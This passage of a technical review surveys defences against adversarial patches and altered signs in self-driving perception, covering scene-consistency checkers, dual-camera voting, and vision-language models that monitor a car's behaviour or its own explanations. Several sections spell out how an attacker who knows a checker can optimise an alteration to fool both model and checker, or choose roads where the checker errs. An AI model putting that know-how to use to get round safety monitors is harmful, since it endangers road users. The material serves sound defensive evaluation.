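PhySense, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, describe, combines more kinds of evidence and is closer to a check of the whole scene. It starts by estimating a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera images, which gives the object's size, position, speed and acceleration. It then collects four kinds of evidence about what the object is:

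- its size, compared with the sizes of known cars, pedestrians and so on
- the texture of its surface, sampled at several random spots
- its behaviour over time, such as turning or stopping
- its interactions with other road users, such as a car yielding to a cyclist

Two objects count as interacting if they are on course to reach the same point at nearly the same time, or if they are close enough to risk a collision. Even if a patch makes the detector call a car a person, the driver behind will still keep a following distance from it, which is evidence that it's a car.

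PhySense represents the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each interaction. A conditional random field, a standard way of choosing many related labels together, assigns a score to every possible set of labels:

$$E = \sum_k \Big[ \sum_f p(y_k \mid f) + w_1(y_k) \sum_b p_b(k) + \sum_j w_2(y_k, y_j) \Big]$$

$y_k$ is the candidate label for object $k$. The first term adds up how well the label fits each attribute $f$ (size and texture). The second adds the probabilities that the object shows behaviours $b$ typical of that label. The third covers the objects $j$ that interact with object $k$, and is larger when the paired labels make sense together. PhySense learns the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from examples, picks the labels with the highest total, and raises an alarm where they differ from the detector's.

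Suppose a patch on the back of a car makes the detector report a pedestrian. With invented numbers, "car" scores 0.80 to 0.01 against "pedestrian" on size, 0.70 to 0.10 on behaviour, and 0.50 to 0.10 on interactions. The patch also corrupts the texture evidence, which now favours "pedestrian" by 0.90 to 0.10. "Car" still has the higher total, 2.10 to 1.11. To change the result, an attacker has to corrupt several kinds of evidence at once, and the size of a car is hard to change.

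To save time, PhySense reuses labels from the previous frame that still match the detector's, and works out only the new or disputed ones. It takes 0.037 seconds on average on a powerful desktop computer, about the time between two frames of ordinary video. Texture analysis is the slowest step. When Yu and colleagues ran PhySense in a simulated car, the delay shifted the car's path by less than three centimetres on average.

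### How much the other objects contribute

Yu and colleagues added patches to two real driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and to simulated drives. PhySense detected between 99.65% and 100% of the resulting mislabelled objects and restored the right label for at least 98%. Its false alarm rate was about 5% on nuScenes and in the simulation, and zero on KITTI. Most of its mistakes were confusions between cars and trucks, which hardly matter for driving. The paper also reports a false negative rate of 5.4% for one nuScenes test, which is puzzling because it says PhySense missed only 0.35% of the mislabelled objects in that test.

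The researchers then removed one kind of evidence at a time, retrained the system, and measured how often it restored the right label.

| Evidence removed | Right label restored |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Of the evidence PhySense uses, only interactions come from the rest of the scene, and leaving them out reduces performance the least. The loss is still substantial at 10 percentage points, more than the gates' contribution to SCEME's ROC-AUC might suggest. But PhySense relies mainly on properties of the object itself. Size, its best evidence, doesn't help with speed limits, because a 35 mph sign and an 85 mph sign can be the same size.

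For the road tests, Yu and colleagues drove a 2023 Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours through car parks, residential areas, main roads and motorways. They attacked with patterns on paper, on screens and from a projector, targeting a small two-door car and an SUV. They copied the recordings from the Tesla's cameras and ran them through YOLOv3, an open-source detector, with PhySense as the checker, so the Tesla's own software wasn't tested. They describe the accuracy as comparable to that on the existing collections, with a slight drop when passing traffic hid the target. As in the PercepGuard tests, screens and projectors often failed outdoors in daylight, so those attacks took place in garages and on roads in the evening.

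The researchers also tried attacks designed to satisfy PhySense. At most 12% of those patterns evaded it on at least one recording, and physical versions rarely worked.

The same paper tests PercepGuard again and reports a detection rate of 95.9%, much as before, but a false alarm rate of 23.3%, more than four times what Man and colleagues had measured. Yu and colleagues found that PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because attacks tend to fail in some frames, which makes an object seem to jump and PercepGuard interprets the jump as high speed. Researchers don't always get the best out of an older system when they compare it with their own, but the gap still shows that a false alarm rate measured on one set of recordings is a poor guide to the rate on another.

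### Two cameras on the same sign

A more recent defence deals with signs and traffic lights directly. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, use two forward-facing cameras, one with a wide view for nearby objects and one with a narrow view for distant ones. (FoV stands for field of view.) The system first smooths the images and reduces the number of colours, which can weaken faint adversarial noise. It also makes the detector's probabilities less extreme. For each frame, it then calculates the entropy of each camera's answers:

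$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$. Entropy is the average of the surprise score over all possible labels, so it is low when the detector is confident. The system uses the camera with the lower entropy and then votes over five to seven frames, giving more weight to sharp, high-contrast frames.

On 100 one-second recordings, the defence cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. For attackers who knew about the defence, the rate fell from 42.1% to 26.4%. "Attacks" here include rain, glare and dirt as well as adversarial noise, and a missed sign counts the same as a misread one. Of the 548 remaining failures, 52 were speed limits misread by 20, and 89 were stop signs read as permission to go.

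Both cameras look at the same sign, so this is not a scene check. A strip of tape changes the number both cameras read. If only one camera is fooled, the system may well use that camera's reading, because it favors confident readings and an adversarial example can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Voting won't reliably remove a phantom either. The system keeps an object that appears in three consecutive frames, and a 125-millisecond flash, long enough to stop the Tesla, lasts almost four frames at 30 frames per second.

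The vote also takes between 167 and 233 milliseconds. At 95 km/h, a car travels about six metres in 233 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues blame this delay for some of the failures on motorways, but their paper gives the share as 12.0% in one place and 24.1% in another.

In a small physical experiment, the researchers printed American road signs, exposed them to 15 combinations of rain, glare, dirt and partial covering, and photographed each one three times from 10 to 50 metres away. The detector failed on 28.7% of these photographs, compared with 31.2% when software added the same disturbances. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference of this size. It also included no moving vehicle. It shows that the simulated disturbances are fairly realistic, but does not show that the defence works on a road. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) wrote in a preprint with the same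 title that the experiment "confirmed" physical transferability, but the journal version more fairly calls it preliminary.

### False alarms on ordinary roads

The physical tests differ in what the researchers attacked, where they did it, and how they measured false alarms.

| Defence | Target of the physical attack | Camera and places | Data behind the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | Nine surfaces with projected signs | Dashcam at night | City streets at night; threshold set to give zero |
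| PercepGuard | One pickup truck | Dashcam in a following vehicle; a garage and a campus street | Real driving videos (5%) and a simulator (8%) |
| PhySense | One small car and one SUV | Tesla Model 3; car parks, garages, residential and main roads | Two collections of real driving (0% and 5%) and a simulator (5%) |
| Two-camera defence | Printed signs | Two cameras, no moving vehicle | No rate, because it outputs a label instead of an alarm |

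The attacks involved few vehicles and places. A pickup truck, a small car and an SUV carried all the patterns in the PercepGuard and PhySense drives, and both studies used screens and projectors mostly in the dark. The high detection rates may not hold in sunlight for printed patterns, which are cheaper for an attacker and work at any time of day. PhySense was also tested against printed patterns, so its results are the most relevant here.

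The false alarm rates come from more varied data, since BDD100K, nuScenes and KITTI are recordings of ordinary traffic. But the rates for PercepGuard and PhySense are per tracked object, and a busy street has dozens of such objects. As with SCEME, a check applied only to speed limit signs would avoid most of these alarms.

It would also be easier to test. Showing with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different signs with no false alarms. If every sign were new, one driver who passes 40 signs a day would need 75 days, and a fleet of 100 such cars could finish in a day. The test requires no attacker, screen or closed road. A carmaker could run the checker on normal trips, without letting it influence the car, and count how often it disagrees with a correctly read sign.

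## What changes when the attacker knows about the check

Recordings of ordinary traffic can show how often a check raises false alarms, but not how it holds up against someone who has studied it. An aware attacker needs one alteration to do two jobs: make the primary model output 85, and make the checker find 85 plausible. If both are networks that process the same pixels, he can look for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes this sum small:

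$$L_{\text{primary}}(x+\delta,\ 85) + \lambda\, S(85 \mid x+\delta)$$

The first term is the primary model's loss for the answer 85, and $S$ is the checker's surprise score for that speed. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much passing the check counts. The attacker follows the gradient of the whole expression, just as he would for a single network.

### Why shared features help the attacker

An auxiliary head is especially vulnerable because anything that distorts the shared features affects both outputs. SCEME's check shares features in this way, and Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *ADC* that, in most settings, over 80% of their attacks passed it.

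How much an extra output adds depends on how differently the two outputs respond to the pixels. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for this. They considered a network with several outputs and asked how far a small change to the image can raise the average error of all of them. For two outputs, the formula reduces to a factor of

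$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

compared with a single output, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two gradients. If the gradients are unrelated, the factor is 0.71, and the attacker needs a change 1.41 times as large to do the same damage. If $\rho$ is 0.8, he needs only 5% more. An auxiliary head that estimates a speed from the features of a sign reader could easily be closer to the second case.

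In Mao and colleagues' experiments, networks with more tasks were harder to fool. *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 935 combinations of tasks on pictures of indoor scenes. It confirmed the result for attacks that limit the total change to the image, but extra tasks did not reliably help against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on two larger networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. Giving the vulnerable tasks less weight in training seemed to help a great deal, but the benefit disappeared under stronger attacks, including one that took the weights into account.

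A scene check requires the outputs to agree with each other, but neither study did. Making outputs wrong but consistent is harder than just making them wrong. When Chen and colleagues attacked both of their networks without trying to make them agree, the consistency score was 0.34, and adding agreement to the attacker's goals raised it only to 0.52. But they say the attack could be improved, so their ROC-AUC of 0.95 may partly reflect a weak attacker.

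A separate checker can still be fooled if it examines the same input the attacker can change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded ten detectors, including the detection head of Metzen and colleagues. Another was a separate network that classified images as original or altered, and it caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner combined this network and the classifier into one function with an extra class for "altered", then ran their usual attack on it. Every attempt succeeded, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. They warn that attacking with the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

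Published defences have repeatedly failed when researchers later tested them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that researchers examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven only made the gradients hard to use, and that another group then broke thirteen more. Extra cameras do not fully solve the problem either, because coordinated changes can affect the representations that a driving model shares across its six views, according to the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026).

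### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a defense that can reject attacks up to a given size can be turned into one that reads inputs correctly under attacks up to half that size, if computing time doesn't matter.

His "detector" is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the right label or refuses. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. It works as follows:

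1. Run the detector on the incoming image $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved the clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, producing $\hat{x}$. The search will find an image that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, so $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. Within that distance, the detector never accepts an image that it labels wrongly, so the label of $x'$ must be right.

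Error-correcting codes follow the same logic. If you send every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Flipping one or two bits leaves an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors, but it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 covers far too many images for this classifier to run in a car, but the classifier can be used to test whether a detector's claimed performance is credible. Tramèr worked out what classifier each of 14 published detectors implied. For detectors with published error rates, he calculated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector for small colour pictures had reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% at a distance of 4. These imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance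 of 2, where the best one he knew of achieved 10%. On handwritten digits, the same detector was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit.

Twelve of the 14 detector claims implied a classifier far better than the best available. Those claims were probably too strong, because most of the twelve groups had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. For defences with mathematical guarantees, the results for classifiers and detectors are close, at 39% for a classifier and 37% for a detector at twice the distance.

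A primary model and a checker that both process the whole image form a detector in Tramèr's sense. His proof still works if "right" means within 20 mph of the true limit. So a claim that such a check stops all faint noise up to some strength implies that a slow sign reader can be very robust to noise up to half that strength, and it should be met with the same scepticism as a claim to have built that reader. A ROC-AUC alone isn't enough for this comparison because it doesn't give error rates at a fixed threshold.

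*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's result constructively. It combines the option to refuse with transduction, in which the system adapts to the unlabelled inputs it has to classify, and shows that in theory the combination reduces the number of training examples needed for robustness.

### Information the attacker can't alter

The argument is no longer convincing when the checker has evidence that the attacker can't change, such as a speed limit from a trustworthy map. The proof still yields a robust classifier, but that classifier also has the map, so its resistance to stickers is unsurprising. Tramèr compares against classifiers that have only the altered image.

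Another reason the theorem doesn't cover stickers and tape is that its proof adds two distances, and Tramèr points out that the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance. Two images may each differ from a third by one small patch, but if the patches are in different places, no single small patch turns one image into the other.

So the best case for a scene check rests on keeping some of the evidence out of the attacker's reach. Let $m(x)$ be the image with the sign blanked out. If the attacker changes only the sign, then $m(x') = m(x)$, and therefore

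$$q(v \mid m(x')) = q(v \mid m(x))$$

for every speed $v$. The checker's estimate stays exactly the same, however clever the alteration is and however much the attacker knows. It also doesn't matter whether he used tape, infrared light or a genuine 85 mph sign stolen from another road, which no search for traces of tampering would notice. His only remaining choice is which number to show, and he will do best with the highest one that passes.

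### Does the blanking hold?

This guarantee assumes that the system covers the right part of the image. The component that finds the sign is usually a network too, and the attacker has altered the pixels it relies on. If he can shift its bounding box, part of the sign may stay visible to the checker.

The nearest evidence comes from defences that find an adversarial patch and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, mostly of this kind, on pictures of people. The area that one defence, SAC, marked as a patch overlapped the real patch by 21% for one type of patch and by less than 0.1% for a more natural-looking type. The defence that located patches best did not protect the detector best. PAD, another of the defences, did well on edited images but worse on photographs of printed patches, because it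 tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

Finding a sign should be easier than finding an unknown patch, since signs have standard shapes and colours. The system only has to mask the region the number came from, plus a margin, whether or not that region contains the real sign. This works only if the sign reader receives just a cropped picture. In a detector that processes the whole image in one pass, pixels outside the box can influence the label, and those pixels would remain in the checker's input. The attacker might still be able to shift the box slightly, so a careful design would try several mask positions and use the lowest estimate when checking for excessive speed.

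Zheng and colleagues also tried attacks designed with knowledge of the defences. These easily got past SAC but hardly affected PAD, which takes about 30 seconds per image. The researchers attribute PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through it. I would not rely on that difficulty to protect a car, because many defences that had it were later broken.

The two defences with guarantees in the comparison are stronger in principle, but they need a limit on the number or size of the patches. With one patch and one common detector, they scored 68.5 and 69.2 out of 100 for finding people, compared with 87.4 for the best defence without a guarantee. The computation required by the better of the two grows exponentially with the number of patches. Blanking out a sign avoids most of that computation because the system covers one known place instead of trying many.

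The other assumption is that the attacker controls nothing outside the sign. It fails against an attacker who has broken into the camera's data, because he can redraw the houses too. It is more reasonable on a real road, but still not safe to rely on. Researchers have fooled cars and detectors with screens at the roadside and on the back of a truck, and either screen could show an image designed to fool the checker. A printed sheet might also work.

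None of the studies above measured how far an object beside the road can shift a speed estimate. I expect this to depend heavily on the checker's design. If the checker uses the share of the image covered by road, buildings and cars, a poster has to change a large area of the image to shift the estimate much. A large network that works directly from pixels may react strongly to a change in a small area. An engineer can measure the effect before building anything else by letting an attacker optimise a patch of fixed size, placed anywhere except on the sign.

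### The attacker also picks the road

Even when both assumptions hold, an attacker can look for a street that the checker gets wrong. For example, a checker could be as accurate in town as the best Madrid model and use a threshold of 17.5 km/h.

Suppose the attacker can choose among 1,000 streets with a 50 km/h limit. If the checker's errors are independent and follow a normal curve, its worst overestimate will be about 24 km/h. On that street it estimates 74 km/h, so a false 90 passes. The attacker can find such a street without touching the car by training a similar network on public street images and running it along every road in town. Carlini and Wagner use the same approach for an attacker who knows the type of defence but not its parameters. The approach works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes, which is likely for a wide, straight road with an unusually low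 limit.

An attacker who knows about the check can search for the streets where the checker is least accurate. An average detection rate doesn't show how much weaker the check is there. The carmaker can run the same search first, and use a map or a stricter threshold on those streets.

### Wrong but plausible

On most streets the attacker has to settle for a small error, and a small error in the limit isn't always a small danger. The energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. A car that reads 35 on a 25 mph street, and drives accordingly, carries

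$$\frac{35^2}{25^2} = 1.96$$

times as much energy. The same step of 10 mph multiplies it by 1.65 from 35 mph and by 1.40 from 55 mph.

Braking makes the comparison worse. Suppose a child runs into the road and a car at 25 mph stops just in time. A car that starts braking equally hard at the same spot from 35 mph is still going $\sqrt{35^2 - 25^2}$, or about 24 mph, when it reaches the child. In practice, the faster car would also travel farther before its brakes came on, so it would reach the child at a higher speed than that.

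A fixed tolerance in miles per hour is therefore most generous where people are most likely to be on foot. A 20% tolerance would match the harm better, since it allows 30 mph on a 25 mph street and 66 mph on a 55 mph road. But the 5 mph it allows on the slower street is far below the smallest error that a check can reliably catch with the accuracy measured so far. A scene check can prevent the worst outcomes of an altered sign, but to prevent the others the car needs another source for the speed limit or an attentive driver.

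### What a convincing test would report

Security researchers broadly agree that a defence needs testing against people trying to beat that particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on protecting language models, argues that testing against fixed attacks and attackers with little computing power makes a good defence look easier to build than it is. It says that most work in its field no longer meets a standard that image researchers set years ago.

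Two recent papers show how to test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests programs that browse the web and states exactly what each attacker knows. The unaware attacker knows the website and the user's task. The aware attacker also knows the defence's inputs and decision rules, but not its internal parameters, and refines the attack separately for each defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tries two aware attacks on an image defence and reports the more successful one as its main result.

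Reporting the worst case can change the ranking. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, PAD and a defence called NutNet had almost the same average score (76.1 and 76.5), but PAD's lowest score was 41.0 and NutNet's was 55.8.

For a check on speed limits, I'd want to see at least the following:

- what the attacker knows, and whether he can alter the sign alone, one more object, or the whole image
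- the detection rate at a false alarm rate measured on ordinary roads
- the highest false speed that passes on each kind of road, including the roads where the checker does worst
- how often the car adopts a dangerous speed with the check and without it
- how hard the aware attacker tried, with the losses he used and the number of attempts

When an attack designed with knowledge of the check fails, either the defence is good or the attack was bad, and a reader can't tell which from the success rate. One useful control is to remove the blanking and run the same attack on the checker alone. If the attack still can't shift the estimate, it was too weak to test the defence.

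## Vision-language models as the checker

A checker can fail without anyone attacking it. A small network trained on ordinary roads has little basis for judging a scene unlike its training data, and it outputs an estimate anyway, as RasterNet did for a dirt road. Engineers can add more dirt roads to the data, but they can't collect examples of every rare scene, such as a fire hose across a lane or a lorry carrying traffic lights.

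A vision-language model has a better chance with such scenes because its training data covers far more than driving. The object in them often looks normal but isn't serving its usual purpose. A stop sign on a billboard, like the one that stopped a Tesla in the GhostBusters test, has the right shape, colour and lettering. To ignore it, a checker needs to know what billboards are for. A small checker would have to learn this from labelled examples, while a general model may already have learned it from ordinary pictures and text.

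In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM), to judge whether a car had behaved properly in unusual scenes. Without extra training, the model was right about 82% of the time. Extra training raised this to 94% on new versions of the scenes it had trained on, but lowered it to about 73% on other kinds of scenes. The comparison somewhat favours the untrained model, because the researchers had chosen its instructions using the same video clips.

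Printed text in the scene can mislead these models too. The attack in *CHAI* (2025) places a sign with optimised wording and colours in view of the camera. The Decoder reports that this attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests on the driving model DriveLM.

### Predict the right action, then look at the car

The check by Adejumo and colleagues has two stages. In the first, the model takes 2.5 seconds of video from the front of the car as input and classifies what the scene requires as continue, slow, stop or wait. The video stops 2.5 seconds before the clip ends, so it doesn't show how the car finally reacts. Most clips last five seconds, so the model usually receives only the first half.

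In the second stage, the model receives a sentence describing the car's motion, for example that it slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop. Software has already put the motion into one of five classes: continued, slowed, stopped, waited or moved off. If $\hat{e}$ is the expected action, $c$ the class of motion and $M(\hat{e})$ the set of motions compatible with that action, the check raises an alarm when

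$$c \notin M(\hat{e})$$

The compatible motions are as follows.

| Expected action | Compatible motion |
|---|---|
| Continue | Continued, slowed |
| Slow | Continued, slowed |
| Stop | Stopped, waited |
| Wait | Waited |

In one clip, the word "STOP" appears on a billboard above a motorway. The model's answer was that the car should continue, because nobody would put a real stop sign there. The car braked to a halt instead, and the check raised an alarm because "stopped" is incompatible with "continue".

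Hiding the outcome, like blanking out the sign in a speed check, keeps the expectation independent of the behaviour under test. This seems to matter more for some models than for others. InternVL3.5-38B named the right action in 22 of 72 clips when it was given only the early part, and in 39 when it was given the whole clip. It may have inferred the right action from what the car did. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was one clip.

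When the expectation was right, the model applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 clips. There are only 20 combinations of action and motion, so a lookup table could do the same job without errors or delay. The model was much worse at interpreting raw numbers. On 80 clips, the check gave 54 correct verdicts when the model received the car's speeds and headings as a list, and 67 when it received them as a sentence. Ordinary software should therefore do the arithmetic in a speed check.

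### Results on 235 generated clips

Dangerous behaviour in strange situations is rare and would be risky to stage on a road, so the researchers listed 112 unusual situations, each with a right and a wrong reaction. They based 42 of them on real incidents, including robotaxis that got in the way of fire crews and a car that drove onto a flooded road. They used NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos 3 to make clips of some of these situations.

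The main test used 235 clips of 15 situations. The car behaved wrongly in 110 and properly in 125. For comparison, the same model judged each clip in a single stage, from the video alone, without the description of the motion or the rule.

| Measure | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Anomaly recall (detection rate) | 0.536 | 0.773 |
| Specificity (share of proper behaviour that passes) | 0.928 | 0.880 |
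| False alarm rate | 7.2% | 12.0% |

The two-stage check missed 25 of the 110 errors, compared with 51 for the single-stage version, but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. This is a clear gain if both kinds of mistake matter equally. But errors are rare on a real road. If the car behaved wrongly in one scene out of 1,000, the two-stage check's alarms would be slightly less trustworthy, with about one in 156 being real, compared with one in 135 for the single-stage version.

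The 235 clips also provide less information than 235 unrelated clips would, because a model that fails on one version of a situation tends to fail on the others. In a variant where people had marked the best moment to end the first stage, half of the 42 errors came from clips of a mural. This variant was right in only 10 of the 31 mural clips, while the single-stage version was right in 19. Without the murals, the variant would have scored 90% and the single-stage version 76%. Three or four different situations could therefore have changed the result considerably.

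The 83% is provisional for two further reasons, both of which the researchers acknowledge. They tried more than 30 versions of an instruction that tells the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them, and chose the one that worked best on these same clips. Every clip is also artificial, so nobody yet knows how well the check works on video from a real car.

### Missed hazards and excess speed

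The check detects needless reactions much better than missed hazards. In the variant with marked times, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless (a recall of 0.929), but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real danger (0.475). The instruction to watch out for pictures may have contributed to this gap, since it makes the model more likely to classify an object as harmless.

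This weakness matters for altered speed limits. The check is good at catching needless reactions, such as those caused by a false low limit, but a false high limit makes the car go too fast for its surroundings, which is more like missing a hazard.

The compatibility rule makes excess speed even harder to catch. Suppose a car misreads a 35 mph sign as 85 on a quiet residential street and speeds up. The model detects no obstacle and predicts that the car will continue. There is no class for accelerating, so the car's behavior counts as "continued" and the check passes. It would pass even if the model had predicted that the car would slow down, because the rule accepts "continued" in that case too. The speeds estimated from the generated videos also aren't precise enough to compare with a limit in mph.

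If a car on a motorway brakes from 100 to 5 km/h for a false speed limit, the rule still allows it when the right action is to continue, because the braking counts as "slowed". But "moved off" doesn't match any expected action, so a car that correctly sets off at a green light would trigger an alarm.

To check speed, the first stage would need to output a range of suitable speeds, and software would compare the proposed speed with that range. This is harder than judging whether to stop. The untrained models that Winter and colleagues tested estimated suitable speeds no more accurately than a fixed guess. Some may still be able to tell 35 from 85 mph, but the test with generated clips doesn't measure that.

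### When the driving model explains itself

Some driving models already put their expectations into words. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs a planned path, and some of these models first write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested whether a monitor could catch errors by comparing the path with the explanation. (This is a different team from the one behind PhySense.)

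Researchers ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from recordings of real drives, collected 150 explanations with their paths, and judged the explanations by hand. An explanation counted as reliable if it was true to the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty failed, and 43 of those described something that the images didn't support. For example, one explanation proposed keeping a distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane.

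Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path they came with. These mismatches were a useful warning, because 7 of the 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

The researchers then asked four language models to find the mismatches. Each model received the explanation and the planned path, first with the path as plain coordinates and then with map data added, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. The table shows how many of the 26 mismatches each model caught and how many of the 74 matching paths it wrongly flagged.

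| Judge | Caught, path only | False alarms, path only | Caught, with lane data | False alarms, with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 21 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 23 | 22 |

The lane data reduced false alarms for every model. Without it, a car following a bend to the right seems to be moving right, which can seem to contradict the explanation "nudge left". As in the study with generated clips, the models did better when software had already interpreted the numbers. Requiring two alarms in a row also reduced false alarms. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

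A match between path and explanation doesn't mean that either fits the scene. Suppose an altered sign leads the driving model to write "speed up because the limit is 85 mph" and to plan a path that speeds up. The two match perfectly because the same false reading affected both. The judge receives the explanation, the path and the lane data, but no camera image, so it can't detect the houses and parked cars.

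The main results also leave out the cases where this problem is worst, because Yu and colleagues tested the judges only on reliable explanations. They found unsafe paths in 9 of the 100 cases with reliable explanations and 8 of the 50 with unreliable ones, so unsafe paths were almost twice as common when the explanation was unreliable. A car would need to check separately, against the scene, whether the explanation is true. Even people find this difficult. A second annotator reviewed 19 hazardous cases that the researchers had picked as reliable but unsafe, and agreed that the explanation was reliable in only 13.

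### Comparing the path with the route

The second monitor in *Causal Scene Narration*, which never raised an alarm in 96 simulated drives, compares the planned path with the route command. It isn't a vision-language model itself, but a set of simple rules for supervising one, based on the Simplex architecture. If the route says to turn left, the last point of the planned path must lie at least 20 degrees to the left of straight ahead. With that point $x$ metres to the side and $y$ metres in front of the car, the angle is

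$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)$$

The monitor applies this rule only before the car enters the junction, because once the car is turning, a correct path points roughly straight ahead from the car's position and would look like a mistake. A second rule treats the car as stuck if the accelerator is on but the car doesn't start moving within about 1.5 seconds.

Neither rule checks for obstacles. If the command is to turn left and the path goes left into a group of pedestrians, the directions agree and the monitor accepts the path. Like a comparison with the model's own explanation, the monitor can confirm that the car is doing what was intended, but not that doing so is safe.

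Li and colleagues tested the monitor in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. The absence of alarms shows that the monitor rarely interferes, but none of the 96 drives tested whether it would catch a wrong turn. Permanently limiting steering to 80% and the accelerator to 90% of their full range lowered the score of the sharpest-steering version of the driving model. The same limits barely affected an ordinary version, whose average score was 32.5 without them and 33.2 with them.

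### A second reader for the sign

A vision-language model can also read the sign itself, alongside the car's ordinary sign reader. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested six models on German road signs. The models identified 1% to 31% of the signs correctly before extra training. Afterward, they did about as well as ordinary networks on clean images and much better on images with added shadows designed to cause errors.

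| Sign reader | Correct on clean signs | Correct with shadows |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-small (ordinary network) | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| YOLOv5-cls (ordinary network) | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| MobileVLM | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 95.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 95.8% | 82.8% |
| NVILA-8B | 99.0% | 86.0% |

The paper's summary gives an average drop of less than 8% under attack, but this figure also covers steering and vehicle detection. For signs alone, the six models lost between 8.6 and 15.8 percentage points, far less than the 39 and 73 points that the ordinary networks lost. Training the ordinary networks on altered images helped only partly, since YOLOv5-cls rose to 69% under attack but fell to 74% on clean signs.

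A car could raise an alarm whenever the two readers disagree. The best version of NVILA misread 0.9% of clean signs, so a driver who passes 40 signs a day would get a false alarm about every three days from NVILA's errors alone. That rate is tolerable if the car responds to an alarm only by waiting before it speeds up.

But a second reader looks at the same sign as the first, like the second camera in the two-camera defence, so one altered sign may mislead both. The shadow attacks also didn't use the internal parameters of the networks they targeted, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who has those parameters and tries to fool both readers.

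### How long the answer takes

The models in these studies vary widely in running time. The table shows each model's time and how far a car travels in that time at 35 mph. The comparison is rough because the tasks and computers differ.

| Model | Task | Time | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA | Reading a sign | 0.08 s | 1.3 m |
| Jev 1.14 | Comparing path and explanation | 0.10 s | 1.6 m |
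| LLaVA-7B | Reading a sign | 0.85 s | 13 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Comparing path and explanation | 3.75 s | 59 m |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Comparing path and explanation | 30.5 s | 480 m |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Two-stage check of a clip | 46.9 s | 730 m |

The last figure is the median for the variant with marked times, and one clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. By then, the car has already stopped for the billboard or driven over the fire hose. The check can therefore review behaviour afterwards, for instance to find dangerous moments in recorded drives, but it can't prevent them. The single-stage version took even longer, at 61.8 seconds, so using two stages isn't the cause of the delay.

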